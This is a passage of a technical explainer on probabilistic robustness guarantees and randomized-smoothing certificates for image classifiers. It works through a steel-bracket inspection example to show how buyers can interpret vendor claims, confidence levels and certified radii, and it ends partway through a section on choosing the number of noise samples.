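# Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine-Learning Systems and How Buyers Can Check Them

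## What a probabilistic robustness guarantee claims

A probabilistic robustness guarantee is a statement that a machine-learning model keeps its output, with a stated probability or confidence, when something disturbs its input. Most research, as Zhao (2025) notes in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Interest in robustness grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that an attacker can usually alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make an accurate classifier return a different class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Ordinary testing does not establish robustness because, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, testing known cases gives no information about disturbances that nobody tried.

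Suppose a factory that stamps steel brackets wants to buy a classifier to inspect them. A camera above the belt takes a 224-by-224-pixel greyscale image of each bracket, and the classifier labels it sound or defective. The line makes 10,000 brackets a day. Defective brackets that the classifier passes reach customers, and sound ones that it rejects are scrapped. The vendor advertises the product as "99.9% robust to noise", and the factory has to decide what that claim is worth.

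Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, built a comparable system from 1,799 images of steel surfaces with six kinds of defect. Their best network classified 99.26% of the test images correctly. When they artificially degraded the images, its accuracy fell to 87.78% at mild intensity and below 40% at higher intensities. They call the system "robustness-aware" but explain that they measured the effect of degradation and guarantee nothing about it.

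### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is the difference between the disturbed image and the original, with one number for each pixel, or 50,176 numbers for the factory's camera. A norm is a rule that turns this list into a single length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

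The choice of norm affects which image changes a guarantee covers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so that 1 equals 255 grey levels. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over the factory's whole image, it would change each pixel by about one level. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels excludes flipping a single pixel from black to white but allows all 50,176 pixels to shift by 8 levels at once, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 7. A buyer therefore can't interpret a "radius" until the vendor names the norm and the pixel scale. Neither norm handles a bracket lying slightly askew on the belt well, because a small rotation can change many pixels by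 a lot.

### Worst-case and random perturbations

A worst-case claim covers every perturbation up to a given size. In the definition that Brau and colleagues use, a classifier *f* is ε-robust at an input *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance ε of *x*.

A certificate is a statement of this kind about one input, and the ε for which it holds is the certified radius. One bad perturbation inside the radius, however improbable, makes the statement false.

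A claim about random perturbations needs a further ingredient, namely a probability distribution from which the perturbation δ comes. It concerns the failure rate under noise,

*p*(*x*) = P[ *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*) ],

which is the share of draws that change the output. Zhao calls one minus this rate the probabilistic robustness of the model at *x*.

A model can withstand random perturbations and still be vulnerable to adversarial ones. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet50, a standard network for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and found small adversarial perturbations for 94.2% of the images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one. For 97.5% of the vulnerable images, none of the random perturbations caused an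 error.

The explanation is geometric. Close to the image, the boundary between two classes is often nearly flat, and only movement straight towards it brings the input closer to crossing. Each input has 150,528 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically puts about 1/388 of its length (one over the square root of the dimension) along any given line. A random perturbation ten times as long as the attack therefore covers about a fortieth of the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary the chance of crossing shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already concluded that a classifier can withstand random noise even at points very close to its boundary. Passing tests with random noise is therefore almost no evidence that a classifier can withstand an attacker.

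The claim the factory needs depends on what disturbs its images. Sensor noise, dust and a flickering lamp are not designed to cause errors, and Zhao argues that in such benign settings keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough. If a supplier profits when bad brackets pass, and can tamper with the parts or the image files, the buyer needs a worst-case claim.

Even in the benign case, the word "noise" does not specify a distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives examples of disturbances that depend on the image: noise may increase in darker regions, and motion blur may depend on how fast the object moves. A vendor who tests with the same mild noise on every pixel may learn little about how the system performs on a belt running at full speed.

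Using random noise also does not make a claim probabilistic in this sense. Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, runs the vendor's model on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, but it gives a worst-case certificate for the voting classifier.

### What "99.9% robust to noise" could mean

Suppose each of the day's 10,000 images is perturbed once. The vendor's phrase could then have at least the following meanings, each of which commits the vendor to something quite different.

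| Reading of "99.9%" | What the buyer can expect in a day |
|---|---|
| For every image, at most 0.1% of random perturbations change the class | At most ten changed results on average, with no kind of bracket worse than 0.1% |
| Averaged over images and perturbations, 0.1% of results change | Ten changed results on average, possibly all from one kind of bracket |
| For 99.9% of images, the failure rate is below a tolerance of, say, 1% | Up to about 110 changed results on average |
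| The classifier is right on 99.9% of images and has a certificate for them at some radius (its certified accuracy) | Ten images on average that are wrong or lack a certificate; no changes among the rest while perturbations stay within the radius |
| The vendor has 99.9% confidence in some bound on the failure rate | Nothing, until the vendor states the bound |

These readings can give very different figures for the same network. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under uniform noise of at most 0.03 per pixel (about 8 levels), the network kept the right class for 97.64% of perturbations on average. For 89.82% of images, the failure rate was 1% or less. Under strong attack, the network's accuracy was zero. A vendor could truthfully report any of these three figures.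 Training on noisy images raised the first figure to 99.12% but left accuracy under strong attack at zero. The results also depended on the shape of the noise. At a noise size of 0.1, the ordinary network scored 61.65% with uniform noise and 44.2% with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve.

Guarantees also differ in what they count as a failure. Zhao compares the output with the model's own output on the undisturbed image. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the true class, and compute their noise scores only over images that the network originally classified correctly. They report that the published code for an earlier training method had included the misclassified images. The difference matters to the factory because, by Zhao's definition, the classifier is perfectly robust on a cracked bracket that it passes as sound under every perturbation.

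Certificates have the same limitation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. They worry that users will assume a "certified" model is secure and leave out other protections. That worry seems fair, although it is a criticism of careless descriptions of certificates more than of the mathematics.

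### Three sources of randomness

Much of the confusion arises because three different things are random, and each yields a probability of its own.

The failure rate under noise is the probability that the model fails on one bracket's image when only the noise varies. It depends on the model, the image and the noise distribution. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so the vendor runs the model on *n* noisy copies of the image, called noise samples, and counts the failures.

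A different set of noisy copies would have given a different count, and a lucky set may contain no failures even when the failure rate is considerable. There is therefore a second probability, the chance that the testing procedure produces a false statement. For certificates, this is called the certificate error rate, α, and the confidence level is one minus α. Using more noise samples makes the estimate more precise but does not improve the model.

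Finally, the brackets themselves vary. If images are drawn at random from the production line, the probability that an image has some property, such as a certificate at a given radius, is the share of brackets with that property. The vendor estimates this share from *N* test inputs, so the estimate also depends on which inputs happen to be drawn. It applies to next month's brackets only if the test inputs are representative of them, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

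Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, observe that the phrase "probabilistic robustness" is ambiguous. It can mean that the input is random and each input either has a certificate or doesn't, or that the input is fixed and we are uncertain whether it is robust. They also complain that practical guarantees end up as a probability of a probability of a probability. They propose a single figure instead, the probability of a correct answer when the input and the perturbation are both random. This figure is easier to read, but it doesn't show whether the failures are spread thinly or concentrated in a few brackets of inputs.

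The nested statement is acceptable if each probability has its own number. For example, for at least 98% of brackets, noise of the stated kind changes the result at most 0.1% of the time, and the procedure behind this statement errs in at most 5% of tests. Here 98% is a share of production, 0.1% is a failure rate under noise, and 5% is the allowance for chance error in testing.

### What the confidence level describes

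A buyer usually wants an upper limit on the failure rate and does not mind if the true rate is much lower. A one-sided confidence bound is such a limit. The tester computes it from the data using a rule that would put the limit below the true rate in no more than a stated share of tests if the test were repeated many times.

If a system completes 2,995 independent trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 2,995, or just under 5%, and it would be smaller for any higher rate.

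Which failure rate the bound applies to depends on how the tester chose the trials. If the tester used 2,995 noisy copies of one image, the bound applies to that image. If the tester drew 2,995 brackets at random and added noise once to each, it applies to the average over the line. Using 599 noisy copies of each of five images supports neither statement, because the sample still contains only five brackets.

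Small tests give weak bounds even when the system makes no errors. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's system refers doubtful cases to a person. It decided 33 test images alone and got all of them right, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such images starts at 89.43%, so an error rate of one in ten would still fit the data.

The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the rule is over repeated use, not the probability that this particular vendor's failure rate is below 0.1%. If 1,000 vendors all have models with a true failure rate of 0.15%, about 11 of the models will get through 2,995 trials without a failure. The rule has then erred in about 1% of cases, well within its 5% allowance, but the statement "at most 0.1%" is false for all 11. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, made the same distinction, as Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) recall in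 *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a probability for the single case requires further assumptions in the form of a prior distribution, which here would describe how good vendors' models tend to be.

Expertise does little to prevent this mistake. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues review a survey that asked 562 Dutch students and researchers to judge six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experienced respondents did no better than the rest. Buyers should consider that the vendor's own engineers may misread their figure.

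### Each bracket, or brackets on average

A pointwise guarantee holds for each input, including the bracket now under the camera. A marginal guarantee holds on average over a population of brackets, so the classifier can satisfy it and still fail badly on some of them.

If one bracket in 200 has a polished finish, and noise changes the result for a fifth of these and for no others, the average failure rate is exactly 0.1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same effect in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the true one. The sets can miss the true answer too often in one subgroup and too seldom in another. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) restates the known result that no finite set of calibration data can give a pointwise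 guarantee, one that holds for each input, without assumptions about the data. Pointwise stability is easier to establish than pointwise correctness, because a vendor can run the model on the same image as often as necessary, but the image has only one true class.

### Questions for the vendor

Before the factory can hold "99.9% robust to noise" against any requirement of its own, it must be able to answer these questions:

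- Does the claim concern the base classifier, that is, the vendor's model as delivered, or a smoothed classifier that votes over noisy copies?
- Does it cover every perturbation up to some size, and if so, in which norm, at what radius and on what pixel scale?
- If it covers random perturbations, from which distribution do they come, and does that distribution resemble what happens on the belt?
- Is a failure a changed result or a wrong one, and how does the vendor count images that the classifier gets wrong without any noise, or on which it declines to answer?
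- Does the claim hold for each bracket or on average, and over which brackets?
- Which number is the failure rate, which is the share of brackets, and which is the confidence level?
- How many noise samples and how many test inputs stand behind these numbers, and who chose them?

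## How randomized smoothing turns noise into a worst-case guarantee

Passing tests with random noise is almost no evidence that a vendor's model can withstand attacks. Randomized smoothing can still use noise to give a guarantee against attackers because it replaces the model's single answer with a majority vote over its answers to noisy copies of the image, and a small change to the image can shift that vote only by a limited amount.

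In 2019 Lecuyer and colleagues used this method to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their proof used ideas from differential privacy, a theory about how much published data reveal about individuals, but the radii it guaranteed were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues then worked out the largest radius the method can guarantee.

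### The theorem

Let *f* be the base classifier and let η be Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* for which P[ *f*(*x* + η) = *c* ] is largest.

Despite its name, *g* is deterministic, because these probabilities are fixed numbers for a given model, image and noise level, although nobody can calculate them exactly for a neural network. Let *p*_A be the probability of the most likely class, A, and *p*_B that of the runner-up. Let Φ(*t*) be the share of the area under a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to the left of *t*. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(*p*), is the point with a share *p* of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

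The theorem states that *g*(*x* + δ) = A for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is less than

*R* = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) ).

The guarantee still holds with a lower bound in place of *p*_A and an upper bound in place of *p*_B, which matters in practice because sampling yields only bounds.

The factory's classifier has two classes, so *p*_B is 1 − *p*_A and the formula simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). Most users also apply this short formula to problems with many classes, by grouping all the other classes together. The guarantee still holds, but the radius is sometimes smaller than the full formula would give. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short formula gives no radius once *p*_A drops to one half, while the full formula may still give one. With *p*_A = 0.45 and *p*_B = 0.10, for instance, the full formula gives a radius of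 0.58σ.

The theorem doesn't depend on how *f* works, so *f* may be a neural network of any design, a set of hand-written rules or even a random function. The bound depends only on the class probability and the permitted perturbations, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the black-box property. A buyer can therefore compute a certificate without seeing the model's weights, if the vendor lets the buyer run the model often enough.

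### The proof for two classes

Suppose the base classifier returns A for a share *p*_A of the noisy copies of *x*, with *p*_A above one half, and an attacker then adds a fixed perturbation δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A if the base classifier returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of *x* + δ. Since *p*_A is all we know about the base classifier, the proof must cover every classifier with that share at *x*, and finding the worst one is enough.

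The noisy copies of *x* form a round cloud with its centre at *x*. The noisy copies of *x* + δ form a cloud of the same shape with its centre at *x* + δ. Any image *z* can occur in both clouds, but it is more likely in one than in the other. Dividing its density in the shifted cloud by its density in the original cloud gives

exp[ δ·(*z* − *x*)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ],

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ and the dot product δ·(*z* − *x*) measures how far *z* lies from *x* in the direction of δ. The further *z* lies in that direction, the higher the ratio, and nothing else about *z* affects it.

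The worst classifier must return A on a share *p*_A of the original cloud but on as small a share as possible of the shifted cloud. It therefore returns A where the ratio is low, which is everywhere behind some flat surface perpendicular to δ, and B everywhere in front. Any other classifier with the same *p*_A would return A for some images in front of the surface and B for a set behind it that is equally likely in the original cloud. Every image in front has a higher ratio than every image behind, so this exchange could only raise the share of A in the shifted cloud. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used an argument of this kind in 1933 to find the most powerful statistical tests.

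What remains is arithmetic on a bell curve. Measured along the direction of δ, the original cloud is a normal distribution around *x* with standard deviation σ. For a share *p*_A of it to lie behind the surface, the surface must stand at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A) from *x*. The centre of the shifted cloud is closer to the surface by ‖δ‖, so there the share of A is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This exceeds one half exactly when the expression in the outer brackets is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ is less than the theorem's radius, σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). The formula also gives the lowest possible share of A for perturbations within that radius. With σ = 0.25 and *p*_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the share of A to 87% at worst.

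### In what sense the bound is tight

The worst-case classifier in the proof is a possible base classifier that produces exactly the probabilities the tester observed. For any perturbation longer than *R*, there is such a classifier whose smoothed version changes its result. Nobody can therefore certify a larger radius, or any larger region that contains the ball of radius *R*, from the two probabilities alone. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves it unchanged, and *R* is the exact distance to its boundary.

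Real networks are not linear, so the nearest damaging perturbation may lie well outside the certified radius. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers with three methods that use only the returned class, each limited to 2,000 queries per image. The successful perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Some of that gap probably reflects the weakness of the attacks, since an attacker who can inspect the weights has better methods, so a buyer shouldn't treat it as a safety margin.

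### CERTIFY and PREDICT

To use the theorem, someone has to estimate *p*_A by running the model. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures, one that issues certificates and one that only classifies.

CERTIFY takes the base classifier, the image, the noise level σ, two sample sizes and the certificate error rate α. It has five steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and count the classes.
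2. Take the most frequent class as the candidate, A.
3. Run the base classifier on *n* fresh noisy copies (they use 100,000) and count how many come out as A.
4. From this count, compute a lower bound on *p*_A with confidence 1 − α, usually by the Clopper-Pearson formula.
5. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies in step 3 are essential because the confidence bound is valid for a class that the tester fixed before looking at the count. If the tester picks the winner and computes its bound from the same copies, the count is biased upwards, because luck helped that class win. Suppose that both of the factory's classes have a probability of exactly one half, so that no certificate is justified. Each class has a chance of up to α of looking like a clear majority. A tester who always computes the bound for the leading class would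 issue a false certificate in either case, and so would be wrong up to twice as often as promised.

A wrong candidate in step 2 does little harm because CERTIFY will almost always abstain. The candidate's true probability is at most one half, so the bound in step 4 will rarely exceed one half. CERTIFY also abstains when the noisy copies divide nearly evenly. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the candidate needs a share of at least about 50.5%.

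CERTIFY returns a false certificate for an image with probability at most α. This bound covers every perturbation inside the radius at once, because the only uncertain quantity is *p*_A. If the lower bound on *p*_A is correct, the theorem guarantees that no perturbation inside the radius changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

PREDICT is for everyday use and needs far fewer copies:

1. Run the base classifier on *n* noisy copies and count the classes.
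2. Take the two most frequent classes.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them.
4. If the *p*-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven from a fair coin, is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

PREDICT doesn't need a separate sample, because its two-sided test already allows for either class to come out ahead. The probability that it returns a class other than *g*(*x*) is at most α. With 100 copies, two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. On ImageNet, at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

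### One bracket, worked through

Suppose the factory certifies a cracked bracket at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, and the model classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies as defective. The observed share is 0.99, and its lower confidence bound is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and multiplying that by σ gives a certified radius of about 0.57.

On the camera's scale, an attacker with that budget could change one pixel by about 145 grey levels, a hundred pixels by 14 levels each, or every pixel by two thirds of a level. None of these changes would turn "defective" into "sound". The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. Its standard deviation is 64 levels at every pixel, and its total length is typically about 56, a hundred times the certified radius.

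Even if all 100,000 copies had agreed, the lower bound would have been 0.99993 and the radius 0.95. No image can have a larger certified radius at this noise level and sample size, so plots of certified accuracy against radius drop suddenly to zero there.

The certificate covers only this image, so the factory would have to run CERTIFY on every bracket to have a certificate for each. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. At that speed, a day's 10,000 brackets would need about 13 cards running around the clock. PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, or 25 minutes for the day's brackets. It is more realistic to run CERTIFY on a set of test images before the purchase and PREDICT on the brackets on the belt.

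The certificate describes the ideal classifier *g*, which would need infinitely many noisy copies, while the belt runs a vote over a finite number that can come out differently each time. Maho and colleagues emphasise this difference. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the result of *g*, but can push the vote close enough to even that PREDICT keeps abstaining, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A buyer who cares about abstentions can use the formula from the proof to ask for a smaller radius within which PREDICT rarely abstains. For the cracked bracket, at least 75% of noisy copies will still come out as defective after any perturbation shorter than 0.40, so PREDICT with 100 copies would abstain only about 3% of the time.

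### What the noise costs

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the model can classify inputs correctly under heavy noise, which ordinary models can't. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed an ImageNet classifier trained only on clean images, with σ = 0.5. Only 0.4% of its results were both correct and certified at any radius, compared with 56.5% when the training images included noise. A vendor therefore can't expect useful certificates just from adding smoothing to a finished product.

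Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier. It passes each noisy copy through a second network that removes the noise, then gives the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies, with the two networks together as the base classifier.

In either case the vendor has to choose σ. More noise increases the radius that can be certified but hides detail in the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives ImageNet results for one denoised classifier at two noise levels. At σ = 0.5 it classified 74.4% of images correctly and certified 64.4% at radius 0.5, but could certify none at radius 2. At σ = 1.0 it certified 24.0% at radius 2, but its accuracy fell to 56.0% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 47.8%.

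Sun and colleagues try to reduce this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level, and a second classifies the image at that level. The guarantee holds within the smaller of the two certified radii, and the procedure divides α between the two steps. They checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. On ImageNet, the method beat an earlier adaptive one at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. But the better of the two fixed noise levels did at least as well at every radius they report, so a factory that knows which radius it needs gains little from choosing σ for each image.

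How much noise hurts the factory's defect detection depends on what the defects look like. Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the eye or the network can average over them. Averaging works for a dent a hundred pixels wide, but a hairline crack one pixel across leaves little to average, and noise of 64 levels may hide it.

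### Accuracy and cost since 2019

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was correct on 67% of images when not under attack. The method of Lecuyer and colleagues had certified 16%. The largest improvement since then came from better denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, as the denoiser for a standard classifier, and trained neither further. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) then trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes.

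| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (accuracy without attack in brackets) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) | 100 |

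The latest row is based on only 100 images. When Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the best version of the 2022 method with their own, smaller classifier, it certified 68% at radius 0.5, so their improvement at that radius is six images. The gains at radius 3 seem more reliable. Overall, a good smoothed classifier now certifies roughly seven in ten photographs at radius 0.5 and fewer than a third at radius 3.

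Better denoisers made the method slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that one diffusion-based method took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image using 10,000 noisy copies. They trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. Its certified accuracy was on average 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

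In the 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues, standard smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies took about 124 seconds per ImageNet image. A method that stops sampling once it has enough evidence took 25 seconds, with almost identical certified accuracy and no loss of the guarantee.

Other shortcuts weaken the guarantee. Several methods skip the noisy copies and train a second network, a surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) reports that its surrogate overstated the radius for about a fifth of test images, typically by around 30%. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration images to correct for such errors. Its surrogate came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of ordinary sampling, and would save as much computation as its training required after about 100,000 images, or ten days of the factory's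 production. The correction is valid on average over images from the same source as the calibration set, which does not include images chosen by an attacker. The guarantee is therefore marginal rather than pointwise.

Lin and colleagues' own method replaces the noisy copies with a mathematical approximation of how noise spreads through the network. It takes 10.8 seconds, and they report 58.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for a model trained without noise. Yet sampling the actual votes of a model trained that way gave almost no correct results. The 58.2% therefore can't describe the majority vote over noisy copies, which is what the theorem covers. A buyer who receives unusually good certificates that took unusually little computation should ask whether they are based on sampled votes.

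### Other norms and high dimensions

Gaussian noise leads to ℓ2 certificates because its density is the same in every direction. Other shapes of noise suit other norms. For the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, Lecuyer and colleagues used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the Gaussian. Uniform noise did better in a comparison by Lin and colleagues, where models trained with it reached 48.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 1, against just under 40% with Laplace noise.

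Robustness is harder to certify in the ℓ∞ norm. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the best ℓ∞ smoothing certificates are converted from Gaussian ones. A change within an ℓ∞ limit of *r* can have an ℓ2 length of up to *r*√*d* in an image with *d* pixels, so the tester divides the ℓ2 radius by √*d*. For the factory's camera, √*d* is 224, so the ℓ2 radius of 0.57 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about two thirds of a grey level.

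To cover shifts of 8 levels at every pixel, the factory would need an ℓ2 radius of about 7. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, that radius would require a σ of at least 1.8, or 470 grey levels. The camera records only 256 levels, so noise that strong would completely obscure the bracket.

A different noise distribution would not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for all base classifiers must have a variance that grows in proportion to *d* at 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise is already about as good as independent noise can be in this respect. The smoothing theorem is convenient because it requires no knowledge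 of the model, but its guarantee must therefore hold for every base classifier, which makes it subject to this limit. The limit does not apply to methods that use information about the network's internals.

### What a certificate leaves open

Suppose a supplier tampers with an image of a cracked bracket so heavily that the classifier labels it "sound" in 99% of noisy copies. CERTIFY will return "sound" with a radius of 0.57, and the certificate will be true. Cullen and colleagues base their main objection on such cases, in which an adversarial example receives a certificate. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the predicted class is right. It does not show that the prediction is correct or that the input is free of tampering.

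They add that a certificate covers only changes measured in its own norm. An attacker can use a change that falls outside the certified ball but is small by another measure, such as a slight rotation. Published radii may even help an attacker by showing where not to search. They therefore advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access, which for the factory would mean keeping the radii from its suppliers.

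These points are correct, but certificates still serve their main purpose. If the smoothed classifier labels a clean image correctly and has a certificate for it, no attacker limited to the certified radius can make it mislabel that image. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers with a known limit. Certified accuracy counts exactly these cases, because the tester computes it on clean images with known labels. A certificate on a received image also tells the user something about the original. If the attacker's limit is smaller than the radius, the original image lies inside the certified ball and would have received the same class. The prediction may still be wrong, but it would have been wrong without the attack too.

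The reply holds only if the attacker can make only small changes. Someone who can overwrite image files can replace the whole picture, and no certified radius helps against that. The factory needs other protections for its files, such as digital signatures. Certificates are more useful where something keeps the changes small, for instance where a person would notice if a part looked altered.

Cullen and colleagues' example of a classifier that always returns the same class applies to factory inspection. If 98% of brackets are sound, a program that always returns "sound" has a certified accuracy of 98% at every radius CERTIFY can reach, but it never catches a defect. The buyer should therefore ask for certified accuracy on defective brackets separately. The average certified radius, another popular measure, is also unreliable. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*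 (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large, and that improvements on easy images dominate it.

### Deterministic certificates

Some methods give certificates without sampling, and so without an α. One such method, bound propagation, takes the set of all permitted inputs and computes, layer by layer, outer bounds on the network's outputs. If the right class has the highest score for every output within those bounds, the certificate holds.

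Lipschitz methods rely on a limit to how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves. Dividing the top class's lead over its nearest rival by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink gives a certified radius. Brau and colleagues note that this calculation takes a single run of the model. They explain that almost every standard network has such a limit, but the certificates are useful in practice only if the designer knows the limit and keeps it small, which restricts how the vendor can build the network. Smoothing can be seen as a way of imposing a limit without restricting the network's design. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability under noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and the theorem also follows from this fact.

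For ℓ2 perturbations, smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks. On CIFAR-10, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a Lipschitz network with 57.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.28. Carlini and colleagues reached 79.3% at radius 0.25 with smoothing, but their classifier was trained on additional images and needed 100,000 runs per certificate instead of one. Lipschitz networks are also getting larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

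For large ℓ∞ perturbations, the order reverses and bound propagation certifies more images. It certifies about 35% of CIFAR-10 images against shifts of up to 8 levels at every pixel, though the networks it uses classify only about half of clean images correctly. Converting the ℓ2 results of Sun and colleagues to the same limit gives less than 10%.

A deterministic certificate applies to the network that actually runs on the belt, with no voting or abstention, but computing it requires the weights, and the vendor must usually have designed and trained the network for the purpose. A buyer who can only submit images and read off classes can still check a smoothing certificate, but doing so takes tens of thousands of runs per image.

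## Choosing the number of noise samples and the confidence level

Checking a smoothing certificate can take 100,000 runs of the model on a single image, so a buyer should know how many runs are necessary. The number depends on the radius the buyer needs, the certificate error rate α, and how consistently the model classifies the noisy copies. The calculations below apply to one image, and errors accumulate when a tester certifies many.

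### The lower bound

Suppose *k* of *n* noisy copies come out as class A. The observed share *k*/*n* may overstate the true share *p*_A, because the sample may have been lucky. CERTIFY therefore uses the Clopper-Pearson lower bound,

*p*_low = inf{ *p* : P[ Bin(*n*, *p*) ≥ *k* ] > α },

where Bin(*n*, *p*) is the number of copies that come out as A if each does so independently with probability *p*, and "inf" means the lower end of the set. In words, the tester rules out every share so small that *k* or more agreeing copies would have had a probability of α or less. The bound is the point where the remaining shares begin. Statistical software computes it in one step, as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1. According to Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, no deterministic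 interval with the same confidence is shorter.

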